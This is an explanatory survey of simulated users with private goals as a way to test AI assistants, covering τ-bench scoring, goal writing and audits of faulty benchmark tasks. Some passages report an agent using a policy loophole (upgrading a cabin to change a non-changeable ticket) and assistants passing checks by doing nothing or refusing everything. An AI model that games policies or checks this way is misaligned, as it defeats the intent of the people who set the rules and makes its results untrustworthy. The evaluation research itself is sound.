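# Simulated users with private goals as judges of AI assistants

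## How an evaluation with a simulated user works

An evaluation with a simulated user tests an AI assistant without recruiting people to talk to it. A second language model plays the person who wants help. This simulated user follows a private goal, a description of what it wants and its constraints and preferences, which the assistant cannot see. When the conversation ends, the evaluation produces a verdict on whether, or how well, the assistant met the goal. Researchers have built such tests for customer service, mathematics tutoring, document writing, phone assistants and financial research.

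Evaluations use simulated users because an assistant that asks questions and acts on the answers is hard to test in other ways. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) reviews the usual options. A fixed collection of test inputs is cheap and repeatable, but it contains no user who can react. Studies with people capture real interaction, but they are expensive and can't be repeated exactly, since even the same participant behaves differently the second time. Observing customers is possible only once a product is live, and it exposes them to whatever the developers are trying out. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Davidson, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the user's lines in a recorded conversation never change, so an assistant can lose marks for a sensible reply that differs from the original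 system's.

Simulated users cost much less than human ones. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent around $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, at more than 20 minutes a conversation. They put the cost of their simulated users at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

### From private goal to verdict

In an example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a mobile phone, a simulated user asks the assistant to send money to a friend who paid for both of their tickets to a show. The request leaves out the friend's name, Theo Nguyen, and the user's share, $85. Each of these facts is a goal element, a piece of the private goal that an evaluator can check separately. The assistant asks which friend it was and then how much to send, and the simulated user answers each question. An assistant that picked a likely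 name from the contact list instead of asking might have paid the wrong person.

Longer tests follow the same steps. Someone writes the private goal, by hand or with the help of a program, and often adds a profile of the user's knowledge, preferences and way of writing. The simulated user opens the conversation, usually with an incomplete request. At each turn, the model in the user's role reads its goal and the conversation so far and writes one message. The assistant then replies, sometimes after using its tools, for instance to look up an order. The instructions for the user's role can be short. The prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the model write a single message at a time, reveal information gradually, and say it does not remember when the assistant asks for a detail missing from its instructions.

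In most designs, the simulated user also ends the conversation. Under the prompt just described, the model outputs the word STOP once it judges the goal complete. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, offers a version that uses one prompt to decide whether to continue and another to write the next message. A cap on the number of turns is sensible, because a conversation could otherwise continue indefinitely if the assistant makes no progress.

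Dou and colleagues put the loop into a compact notation. They write $\pi_u$ for the simulated user, $\pi_a$ for the assistant and $\pi_r$ for the rater that gives the verdict. At turn $t$ the simulated user produces a message $y_u^t$ and the assistant a reply $y_a^t$:

$$(I_u, S_u, H_{t-1}) \xrightarrow{\;\pi_u\;} y_u^t$$

$$(I_a, H_{t-1}, y_u^t) \xrightarrow{\;\pi_a\;} y_a^t$$

Here $I_u$ is the information that only the simulated user has, including the private goal, and $S_u$ is the simulated user's message style. $I_a$ is the assistant's own information, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation through the previous turn. The model reads what is to the left of each arrow and writes what is to the right. Each message is randomly sampled, so two runs with the same goal can go differently. When the conversation ends at turn $T$, the rater judges either the whole history $H_T$ or an outcome $o$ extracted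 from it, such as a finished document.

The private goal appears in the first formula but not the second. If it appeared in both, the phone assistant would read that Theo Nguyen should get $85 and send it. That would test whether the assistant can carry out a complete instruction, but not whether it notices a gap, asks about it and uses the answer. Dou and colleagues call the difference between $I_u$ and $I_a$ information asymmetry. They treat it as essential because the assistant could otherwise finish the task without engaging with the user. They also consider it realistic, because people rarely state everything at the start, and many of their instructions only take shape as the conversation goes on.

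The asymmetry also covers knowledge and tastes. A student lacks knowledge that the tutor has, while someone who wants a letter written has background facts and tastes that the assistant lacks. *PersonaForge* (2026), a system for generating realistic users, gives the simulated user a persona, memories and a task scenario, while the assistant gets only the user's messages and the outputs of its own tools. Keeping the goal out of the assistant's prompt achieves little if the simulated user recites all of it in the first message. Leakage, where the simulated user reveals parts of the goal that the assistant did not ask for or earn, turns the test back into a test of following complete instructions.

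The verdict can come from three places:

- **The simulated user.** In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of assistants for financial research, the simulated user checks every goal at each turn and cites the messages or files that support its finding. It may close the session only when the evidence covers every core goal.
- **A separate judge**, meaning another model that reads the conversation and the private goal. *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on long pieces of work, keeps the two jobs apart in this way: one model plays the user and keeps track of which hidden requirements the assistant has dealt with, and graders with checklists assess the finished work.
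- **An end-state check**, an automatic comparison of what the assistant left behind, such as a database, with the correct result.

### Simulated users before language models

Simulated users predate the models that now play them. Balog and Zhai trace one of the earliest to Eckert and colleagues in 1997, who worked on spoken-dialogue systems, the kind that answer telephone enquiries. Their program chose the user's next action from a table of probabilities that depended only on the system's last action. The program had no goal, so each reply could fit the question before it while the replies together made no sense. Later versions could run forever if the user kept changing its answer to the same question. In 2004 Pietquin gave the simulated user an explicit goal, a list of slots and values such as a destination and a date, along with a memory of what it had already mentioned and some probability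 of giving up. The goal kept the user consistent and made automatic scoring possible, since a program could count how much of the goal the system had met.

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, Cambridge, 2007) introduced the design that became standard. It splits the simulated user's goal into constraints and requests, $G = (C, R)$. In the paper's example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the bar's name, address and phone number. The simulated user turns these into an agenda, a stack of things to say with a goodbye at the bottom, and takes one or more items off the top at each turn. If the system mistakes the request for one about a wine bar and also asks about price, the simulated user puts a correction on top of the stack and answers the price question in a later turn. The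 team trained a dialogue system with this simulated user and then tested it with 40 people. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations.

Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, applied the same design to booking cinema tickets. Their version already had nearly every part of a present-day evaluation. They drew the goals from labelled conversations between people, and the assistant "knows nothing about the user goal". A conversation succeeded only if the assistant answered all the user's questions and booked the right tickets within the turn limit. They accepted the odd result that a conversation counted as a failure even when the assistant correctly reported that no ticket in the database fitted the user's constraints.

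The labour involved held these programs back, since each new subject needed new rules or a new set of labelled conversations to train a model on. Language models that follow a prompt removed most of that work. Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*, generated the user's side from a goal and a few example conversations. Davidson and colleagues did much the same with two examples, and let the model end the dialogue itself. Each conversation scored 1 if its final state satisfied everything in the goal and 0 if it did not. They aimed for the success rate that people reach with the same system rather than the highest possible rate, because a simulated user that always gets what it wants may simply be giving the system information more efficiently than a person would. Outcome calibration is the closeness of the simulated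 and human success rates. To establish the human rate, they collected 1,165 conversations from eight people.

### τ-bench and its successors

Much of the recent work that compares simulated users with people uses a single benchmark, τ-bench. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants, released it in June 2024, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) describe it in full in *τ-bench*. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

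The simulated customer receives private instructions. In one task it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know the saving both ways. Mei is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The assistant cannot see these instructions. It has a policy document with rules (for example, a customer can exchange an order only after delivery) and tools that read and change the shop's database. The customer cannot see the assistant's tool calls. The conversation stops when the customer's model outputs a stop marker, and the assistant may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

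A program then computes the score:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. For Mei Davis, the bottle must be returned and refunded to a particular credit card, with no other change. The second factor is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An assistant that processes the right return but leaves out one figure scores 0. τ-bench uses the simulated user to produce the conversation, but the score depends only on the final database and a text search for the required facts, not on whether Mei was happy with the service.

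This works only if the instructions and the policy together allow exactly one final database. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each set of instructions after trial runs until they could find no ambiguity. They also concede that a score of 1 may not be enough for real success. For example, an assistant might make the return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct.

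Because both sides write at random, one success may be luck. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of the same task. If $c$ out of $n$ trials of a task succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ stands for the average over tasks. Take a task with 6 successes in 8 trials. Its pass^1 is 0.75, its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54, and its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for at least one success in $k$ trials and so rises with $k$ where pass^k falls. For a customer-service assistant the stricter measure seems the right one, since a customer gets one conversation and not the best of several. The best model in the original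 tests, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of shop trials and 35.2% of airline trials, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

In τ-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. A customer whose mobile data has stopped working can check the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode. The assistant can change the account but not the phone, so it has to talk the customer through those steps. The researchers built the tasks from small functions. One creates a fault, another repairs it, and a third tests whether the repair worked, for instance whether the phone has service. Combining these functions gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Success in telecom depends only on the tests of the final state. Some of the tasks also include a short profile of the customer, who is either comfortable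 with the technology or struggles with it.

As a control, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks with no user, giving the assistant both sets of tools so that it could fix the phone itself. Success dropped by around 20% when the assistant had to work through a customer, which is fairly direct evidence that the conversation adds difficulty beyond working out the solution.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 internal documents, and corrected wrong or ambiguous answers in the older tasks. Success in banking still depends on making the right changes to the database. In the comparison Sierra published with the voice tasks, text assistants with reasoning scored about 85%. This is far above the 2024 scores, but the corrections make the two sets of figures only loosely comparable. In banking, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored about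 25%.

The fixed tasks and automatic check make these benchmarks convenient for studying simulated users themselves. A researcher can have a person play the customer and leave the assistant, tools and scoring unchanged. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the customer's role on 165 τ-bench tasks, and found the models more uniform and more cooperative. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), researchers gave 18 τ-bench tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout.

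## Writing the private goal and the standard for meeting it

A private goal like "you want to change your flight" is enough for a simulated user to start a conversation, but it is nearly useless as a standard for judging the assistant.

Schatzmann and colleagues split a goal into constraints and requests, which together cover the result the user wants and the limits on it. A goal for free conversation must also separate hard constraints, which the user will not give up, from preferences, which the user will trade away under some conditions. *TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether coding assistants learn from corrections, records each preference with its exceptions and the conditions under which it applies. It also separates lasting preferences from facts specific to one task.

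The goal should also state what the user knows and what the user is wrong about. *UserSWE* (2026), another test of coding assistants, varies this systematically. Its simulated users describe a problem either precisely or as a vague impression. Some don't explain the cause, some guess it correctly, and some make a plausible but mistaken guess. The mistaken guess is useful because an assistant that goes along with the user will fix the wrong thing.

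It is also easy to forget to specify what the user would accept instead and when the user would give up. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked the airline and shop tasks in τ-bench by hand and found one whose answer key left out the customer's fallback. The customer will pay up to $100 to change a flight and, if the change costs more, wants a new basic economy ticket. The right result was a $54 booking, but the answer key contained no booking, so an assistant that did what the customer wanted would have failed. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) simulates users of role-playing chatbots with a model that outputs a quit marker at the point where the real user would leave.

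### A traveller who wants to move a flight

Take a traveller who writes to an airline's assistant, "I need to move my flight." Privately, the traveller wants to arrive before noon on Tuesday, pay at most $100 more, keep an aisle seat, avoid a connection and receive a written confirmation. That makes five goal elements, each with its own acceptance rule:

| Goal element | Kind | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
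| Arrive before noon on Tuesday | Hard constraint | The scheduled arrival is on Tuesday, earlier than 12:00 local time at the destination. |
| Pay at most $100 more | Hard constraint | The fare difference and all fees, including any seat fee, come to $100 or less. |
| Keep an aisle seat | Preference | The new booking shows an aisle seat. Another seat passes only if no flight that meets the other rules has an aisle seat free, and the traveller agreed before the change. |
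| Avoid a connection | Preference | The traveller does not change planes. A connection passes only if every flight without one breaks the time or price limit, and the traveller agreed before the change. |
| Receive a written confirmation | Required result | After the change, the traveller gets an email whose flight, time and price match the booking. A promise to send one does not pass. |

Writing the standard is mostly a matter of deciding edge cases. A flight that lands at exactly noon fails, and a change that costs exactly $100 passes. A $90 fare difference plus a $15 seat fee fails, though an assistant that checked only the fare would wrongly count it as a success. The preferences must also be ranked. Under these rules, a middle seat on a flight without a connection ranks above an aisle seat on a trip with one.

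The traveller knows the booking reference but not the fare rules or which flights have seats. If no flight meets both hard constraints, the traveller would rather keep the old ticket, so the assistant should leave the booking unchanged and explain why. The traveller ends the conversation when the confirmation arrives, when they learn that no flight meets the constraints, or when the assistant asks the same question for the third time.

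All five rules could pass even if the assistant had also cancelled the return flight by mistake. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a checklist for tests of this kind, which includes checking the parts of the final state that should not have changed. The traveller's goal as a whole therefore needs the condition that everything else in the account stays as it was.

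### By hand, by model or from real sessions

A person who writes goals by hand can design each one to test a particular rule in the assistant's policy and work out the correct result in advance. Yao and colleagues wrote the τ-bench tasks this way. The method is slow, and the audits of those tasks show that even careful writers make many mistakes.

A model can produce goals in far larger numbers. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests what assistants remember about the people they help, using 50 generated users with 31 hidden facts and preferences each. Because the users are synthetic, all 1,550 targets could be set in advance, without the privacy problems or labelling costs of using real people. The tasks needed two checks. A critic that sees only the task statement rejects or rewrites any task that gives the hidden fact away. A second check, which uses both the task and the hidden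 fact, tests whether the task could plausibly bring that fact up. If it could not, a low score counts as a fault in the task and not in the assistant's memory. These checks catch goals that are too easy or impossible to uncover, but they can't show that a real person has ever had such a goal.

Goals taken from real sessions include requests that a designer would not think of, in roughly their true proportions. But a log records only what one user told one assistant. If a traveller's log ends with the booking of a flight that lands at 11:20, it may not show whether arriving before noon was a requirement, a preference or a coincidence, so whoever extracts the goal has to guess.

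*UserSWE* combines handwritten user types with records of real sessions, which set how often each type occurs. It seems sensible for most evaluations to divide the work this way, using logs to learn what people ask for and having someone who knows the policy write the acceptance rules.

A check can be wrong if its writer doesn't know the policy. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote the check for an airline task from *τ²-Bench* after seeing the task, the tools and the database, but not the airline's policy. The customer was a silver member, and the policy allows silver members one free bag on a basic economy ticket. The system saw no bags on basic economy tickets in past bookings and concluded that the free allowance was zero, but the bookings recorded only what travellers had chosen to bring.

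### Several good results, one marked correct

Suppose two Tuesday flights suit the traveller. One lands at 9:40 and costs $80 more, the other lands at 11:15 and costs $60 more, and both have an aisle seat and no connection. Both satisfy the rules in the table. If an end-state check stores only one of them as the correct answer, it wrongly fails an assistant that books the other.

Cuadron and colleagues found this fault in several τ-bench tasks. In one, the policy allowed the customer either no bags or three free ones, but the answer key accepted only the booking with no bags. More often, the instructions left out a detail that the answer key depended on. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and only one counted as correct. By their count, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked enough detail. They estimate that errors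 and inconsistencies in the tasks capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

These faults can change which assistant looks best. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.3%, behind Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3% and Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking at 58.5%.

The writer can repair such a task by adding a tie-breaker to the private goal, for example that the traveller wants the cheapest suitable flight. This keeps the automatic comparison simple, but it produces simulated users who have a firm preference about everything. The writer can instead accept every result that satisfies the user, either through rules like those in the table or through a list of valid outcomes, which Cuadron and colleagues added to some tasks. This takes more work but lets the simulated user be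 as undecided as a real one.

A second look at the tasks does not always catch the errors. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for having a unique correct database and manually verified answers, citing the benchmark's own paper for the verification. Five months later Cuadron and colleagues published their corrections. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, now bases its main airline results on only 26 of the 50 tasks. The excluded tasks have faults such as wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and dates already in the past. Many of Sierra's corrections in *𝜏³-Bench* came from outside audits like these. An evaluator who relies on a published set of goals should probably work through a sample by hand, with the policy open, before trusting any score.

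### When the policy forbids the goal

The traveller may have a type of ticket that the airline does not change. The assistant should then refuse, but a judge that checks only whether the traveller got the new flight will mark the refusal as a failure. τ-bench avoids this problem by counting an unchanged database as the correct result for such requests. However, an assistant that understood nothing can then pass simply by leaving the database unchanged.

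Zhu and colleagues found that an assistant that returns immediately without doing anything passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. A GPT-4o assistant that attempted the airline tasks passed only 35%. An assistant that writes all the data it can reach into the conversation does slightly better than the one that does nothing, passing 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of shop tasks, because a few tasks are graded only by searching the assistant's messages for a required piece of text.

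A refusal therefore needs its own acceptance rule. For the traveller, the assistant must leave the booking unchanged, explain that the fare does not allow changes, and mention any permitted alternative. It helps to include a matching task in which the request is possible, because an assistant that refuses everything does well on the blocked task and badly on its counterpart. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 96 blocked shop tasks with a feasible one. Some of the blocked tasks need an operation that the shop does not support, some require two incompatible results, and some contain an obstacle that the assistant can discover only by looking up the order.

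The standard is harder to write when the policy itself is unclear. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the model, describes a case from *τ²-Bench* very close to the traveller's. The customer held a basic economy ticket, whose flights the airline does not change, so the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. But the policy does allow a change of cabin, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights, which was scored as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but concedes that in other contexts a clever way around a restriction could count as gaming the rules.

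Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that such ambiguities affect seven of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*. Three models averaged 37% on those seven tasks and 51% on the rest. GPT-5, the strongest on the unaffected tasks, scored 32.4 percentage points lower on the affected ones, while the other two dropped by around five. Cao takes this as evidence that the seven tasks are not just harder, since added difficulty should lower a strong model's score less. Seven tasks are a small sample for that argument, but Sierra's revisions for *𝜏³-Bench* are also evidence of the ambiguity. Two tasks depend on the same upgrade-first route, and Sierra changed the customers' instructions to allow it in one and rule it out in the other. Cao argues for adding one clarifying sentence to the policy instead, which would also settle the question for every future task.

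The shop tasks did not have this problem, although the shop's policy has gaps too. The shop's tools reject a second change to an order, so the assistant cannot act on a doubtful reading of the policy. The airline's tools leave several of these checks to the assistant. In the traveller's task, the writer has to decide before the test whether buying a $60 upgrade and then changing the flight for $30 is an excellent answer, at $90 in total, or breaks the rules.

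### One bad session, one permanent complaint

Goals and user profiles drawn from real sessions can reflect the faults of the assistant in those sessions. Usually, a model reads a finished conversation and summarises the user in a label or profile, which is then given to the simulated user. If the old assistant gave useless answers and the user became angry, the summary may describe the user as "easily frustrated", and the simulated user will then be angry even at a new assistant that does everything right.

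Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, give a precise condition for this error. Let $\hat z$ be the label, $h_{t-1}$ the conversation so far, $u_t$ the user's message and $a_t$ the assistant's reply. The label depends on the assistant if, at some turn,

$$P(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, a_t) \neq P(\hat z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

A label fails this test if knowing the assistant's reply changes how likely the label is to be true, as with "ends up frustrated". "Has flown twice before" passes because nothing the assistant writes can alter it.

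In their worked example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the good item 80% of the time and the poor one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its sessions ended in a purchase. If the sessions are labeled by how they ended, half the simulated users will be buyers whatever the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always picks the good item should have a success rate of 80%, but its rate in the simulation is still 50%.

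The distortion also appeared in a comparison with people. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulated users on conversations between people and nine shoe-shopping assistants, then tested them with four new assistants. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn and had a negative-sentiment rate of 11.9%. Simulated users with fixed labels based on whole conversations wrote 25.4 words per turn and had a rate of 26.8%. A version that updated the user's state at each turn, and also had information about the new assistant, came close to the human figures, at 11.8 words and 12.2%.

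The person writing the goal can avoid this problem by recording only what was true before the conversation, along with rules for how the user reacts. The traveller's profile should not include "annoyed about fees". It can say that the traveller has little patience and becomes curt when asked for the same detail twice, so the assistant still has a chance to avoid annoying them. Evidence from several sessions also helps separate a trait from a reaction. The extraction prompt in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instructs the model to list only recurring preferences and to write "unknown" when it finds no strong evidence about a person's background.

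### Goals that change midway

People also change their minds, or suggest a change and then drop it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle this on 414 tasks in tool use, programming, database queries and school mathematics. The user reveals each task over several messages. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the assistant has to work out the cost.

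Every task has four versions. In the first, the user supplies the facts without interruption. In the second, the user asks two clarifying questions that change nothing. In the third, the user proposes a change, such as two bags instead of four, and then rejects it. In the fourth, the user proposes the same change and accepts it. In the bag example, the correct answer is $300 in the first three versions and $150 in the last. The clarifying questions are a control, because any extra conversation might confuse an assistant.

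| Version | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
| Clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Change accepted | 49.9% |
| Change rejected | 47.4% |

More than half of the damage from a rejected change comes from talk alone, but the rejected proposal also does harm. Chen and colleagues examined answers from ten models that were right without an interruption but wrong after a rejection, and found the rejected content in 59.6% of them. The revised tasks were not much harder in themselves. When given everything in one message, the models scored 91.7% on the original tasks and 90.9% on the revised ones.

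Chen and colleagues also checked their simulated users by hand, inspecting 2,345 turns from 500 conversations. Of the 2,317 messages meant to deliver part of the task, 98.6% did so properly, and every message inspected fitted the assistant's previous reply. This is reassuring about the delivery of facts, but it is little evidence of whether a model can change its mind convincingly, because a script inserted the proposals and decisions as fixed text and the simulated user had instructions not to introduce or reverse any change itself.

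That restriction is worth copying when the verdict depends on a change to the goal. For example, if the traveller is to ask midway about raising the limit to $150, the writer should record in advance when the traveller asks, whether they raise the limit, and which price rule applies afterwards. If the traveller drops the idea, a $130 change still fails. Without this record, a judge cannot tell a planned change of goal from goal drift, in which the simulated user abandons, alters or invents parts of its own goal.

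## Building the simulated user and keeping it on its goal

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose language model with the private goal in its prompt. To make it sound more like a person, a builder can add a profile drawn from a real person's conversations, or use a model trained to write the user's side of a chat. But the trained models often lose parts of the goal, which is a serious problem when the verdict depends on every part of it.

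### A general model with a prompt

A prompted model needs no training data, and changing its goal only requires editing the prompt. But its developers trained it to be an assistant, and telling it to act as a customer doesn't undo that training. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real chatbot users wrote a median of 34 words for each piece of their goal they conveyed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 83 in the user's role.

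A model playing the user can also fall back on its habits as an assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) set up 2,000 conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant, claiming not to know, asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise answered its own question. In another 2,000 conversations, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o mini did better on both tests, so a stronger assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user.

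Google Research's *ConvApparel* adds two more faults, unusual patience and sometimes encyclopedic knowledge of the subject. A simulated traveller might put up with the same question five times, or know fare rules that, according to the private goal, they don't know.

The assistant's score also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, the success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to nine percentage points across user models.

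### Adding a profile from real conversations

A prompt can describe the user's manner, as τ-bench does when it makes Mei Davis sad and "very brief", but *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate such instructions. A model told to be an angry or upset customer may write stage directions such as "sniffling" into its messages, or present its complaints as a neatly structured list of requests.

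Models also differ in how much they exaggerate the behaviour they are told to show. Zhu, Tan and colleagues ran the shop tasks with the behavioural instructions, a few adjectives in the customer's prompt, and again with only the task. The assistant was GPT-4.1 throughout. When GPT-4o played the customer, removing the instructions raised the assistant's success rate from 60.5% to 77.2%. With GPT-5 as the customer, the rate rose only from 75.4% to 77.2%.

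RealUserSim bases its simulated users on real messages instead of adjectives. It used a model to extract 7,275 user profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each profile has some demographic details and up to 15 commands, with quotations from the person's own messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and the quotation with it is "hmm i think the older people". The quotation shows how strong the habit is, which helps prevent caricature. The same method would suit the traveller who becomes curt when asked for a detail twice, because a sample message such as "already sent it, see above" gives the model more information than the word "curt".

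To test the profiles, Zhu, Tan and colleagues removed any quotations that came from the conversation under test, then used simulated users to recreate 600 real conversations. A judge model compared each copy with the original on five aspects of the user's behaviour. The profiles raised the overall match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without a profile, while the average for the other four aspects rose from about 7% to only 33%. Wording and typing habits were the hardest to reproduce, at 26.2%. GPT-4o played the user, the assistant and the judge, so these figures depend heavily on how one model judges a match.

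Profiles can also exaggerate a user's traits. In conversations about technology, the match on technical knowledge fell from 99% to 89%, because an instruction to use technical terms accurately made some users more expert than they had been in that conversation.

On τ-bench, adding profiles to the task lowered the assistant's average success by 3.2 points for the airline and 3.5 for the shop. Zhu, Tan and colleagues call this a realistic stress test, but they assigned chatbot users' profiles to customers at random and had no human success rate to compare with, so the drop alone doesn't show that the simulation became more realistic. The effect also varied widely by customer model. In the shop, the profiles lowered success by 15.5 points with one model and raised it by 5.7 with another. Comparisons with human ratings provide better evidence for profiles, and Dou and colleagues also found them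 helpful by that measure. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) extends the idea by deriving the commands from a learned numerical representation of the user.

### Training a model to write as a user

Developers normally use chat logs to train assistants to predict the reply to a user's message. Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM, to predict the user's messages.

A conversation with three user messages gives four training examples. For the opening message, the model sees only a short summary of what the person wanted. For each later message it also sees the conversation up to that point. After the assistant's final reply it has to produce a marker that ends the conversation. Training minimises

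$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta\left(y_u^t \mid I_u, H_{t-1}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $y_u^t$ is the message that the person really wrote at turn $t$, $I_u$ is the summary and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the person's actual words.

The summary has to be vague, because a model that receives every detail repeats it. But a model trained without a summary can write like a user and still be hard to direct towards a particular task, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) points out.

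UserLM's larger version has eight billion parameters and was trained on about 344,000 WildChat conversations. It kept to the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests and to its request in 95% of the diversion tests. It scored 63.5 out of 100 on ending the conversation when the real person had, a measure that penalises stopping too early and too late, while GPT-4o scored 1.4.

Naous, Laban and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They take the lower figure as the more realistic one, but UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain commands, 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users also forget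 things and add demands, but nobody had people bring the same 65 problems to the assistant, so some of the 17-point drop may come from flaws in the simulated user.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue against training on exact wording, since the same person could express the same disagreement bluntly or sarcastically. Their model first writes out the user's state under six headings (belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication) and then writes the message. They train it by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, and a judge model rewards those whose states better fit what the real person wrote.

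Across six collections of comments, reviews, emails and chats, HumanLM's scores were on average 16.3% higher than the best alternative's. Models trained to imitate wording did worst, copying the person's tone well but often taking the opposite view. In a test with 111 people, each participant answered a Reddit post and then rated three simulated answers. HumanLM's answer was the closest to the participant's own 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. However, its smallest gain was on conversations with AI assistants, where the score rose only from 5.83 to 6.08 on a 100-point scale. HumanLM seems better suited to predicting how someone will react to a post than to playing a customer with a task.

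*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* instead trains the model to write messages that a judge can't tell from the real person's. The reward stops rising at 5 on the judge's seven-point scale because, in early runs, the model learned to write messages that seemed more human than the real ones. The researchers then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. In chats, they chose this model's message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to match the content of the person's reply.

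Training a simulated user on conversations from a single service can help it keep to its goal, as well as improve its style. Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, used 2,500 phone conversations about car servicing, each labelled with the caller's goal. Their simulated caller picked the right transport option, such as waiting at the dealership, 80.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the best prompted model.

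### How simulated users lose the goal

Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations in which two small prompted models played the user. They sorted the failures into five types, shown here with an equivalent for the traveller who wants to move a flight:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What the traveller might do |
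|---|---|---|
| Confusing or forgetting parts of the goal | 33% | Ask to cancel the flight instead of moving it |
| Contradicting the goal or the facts | 23% | Accept a $130 change, or invent a card number |
| Ending at the wrong time | 21% | Leave before the confirmation arrives |
| Running out of turns | 12% | Discuss seats until the turn limit and never book |
| Fixing on one part of the goal | 11% | Keep demanding an aisle seat when no flight has one |

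Any of these errors can make the verdict wrong. If the traveller accepts a $130 change, an end-state check fails the assistant for doing what its user asked. An error can also favour the assistant, for instance when the traveller drops a demand the assistant was struggling to meet.

Mehri and colleagues also scored five models of different sizes on how well they kept to each part of their goals. On τ-bench's shop tasks, the models pursued at least 96% of their main objectives but followed only 37% to 46% of their rules of conduct, such as revealing little about themselves. The scoring for rules is strict because one slip counts against a rule for the whole conversation, but the models still had more trouble with how to behave than with what to ask for.

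### Tracking each goal element

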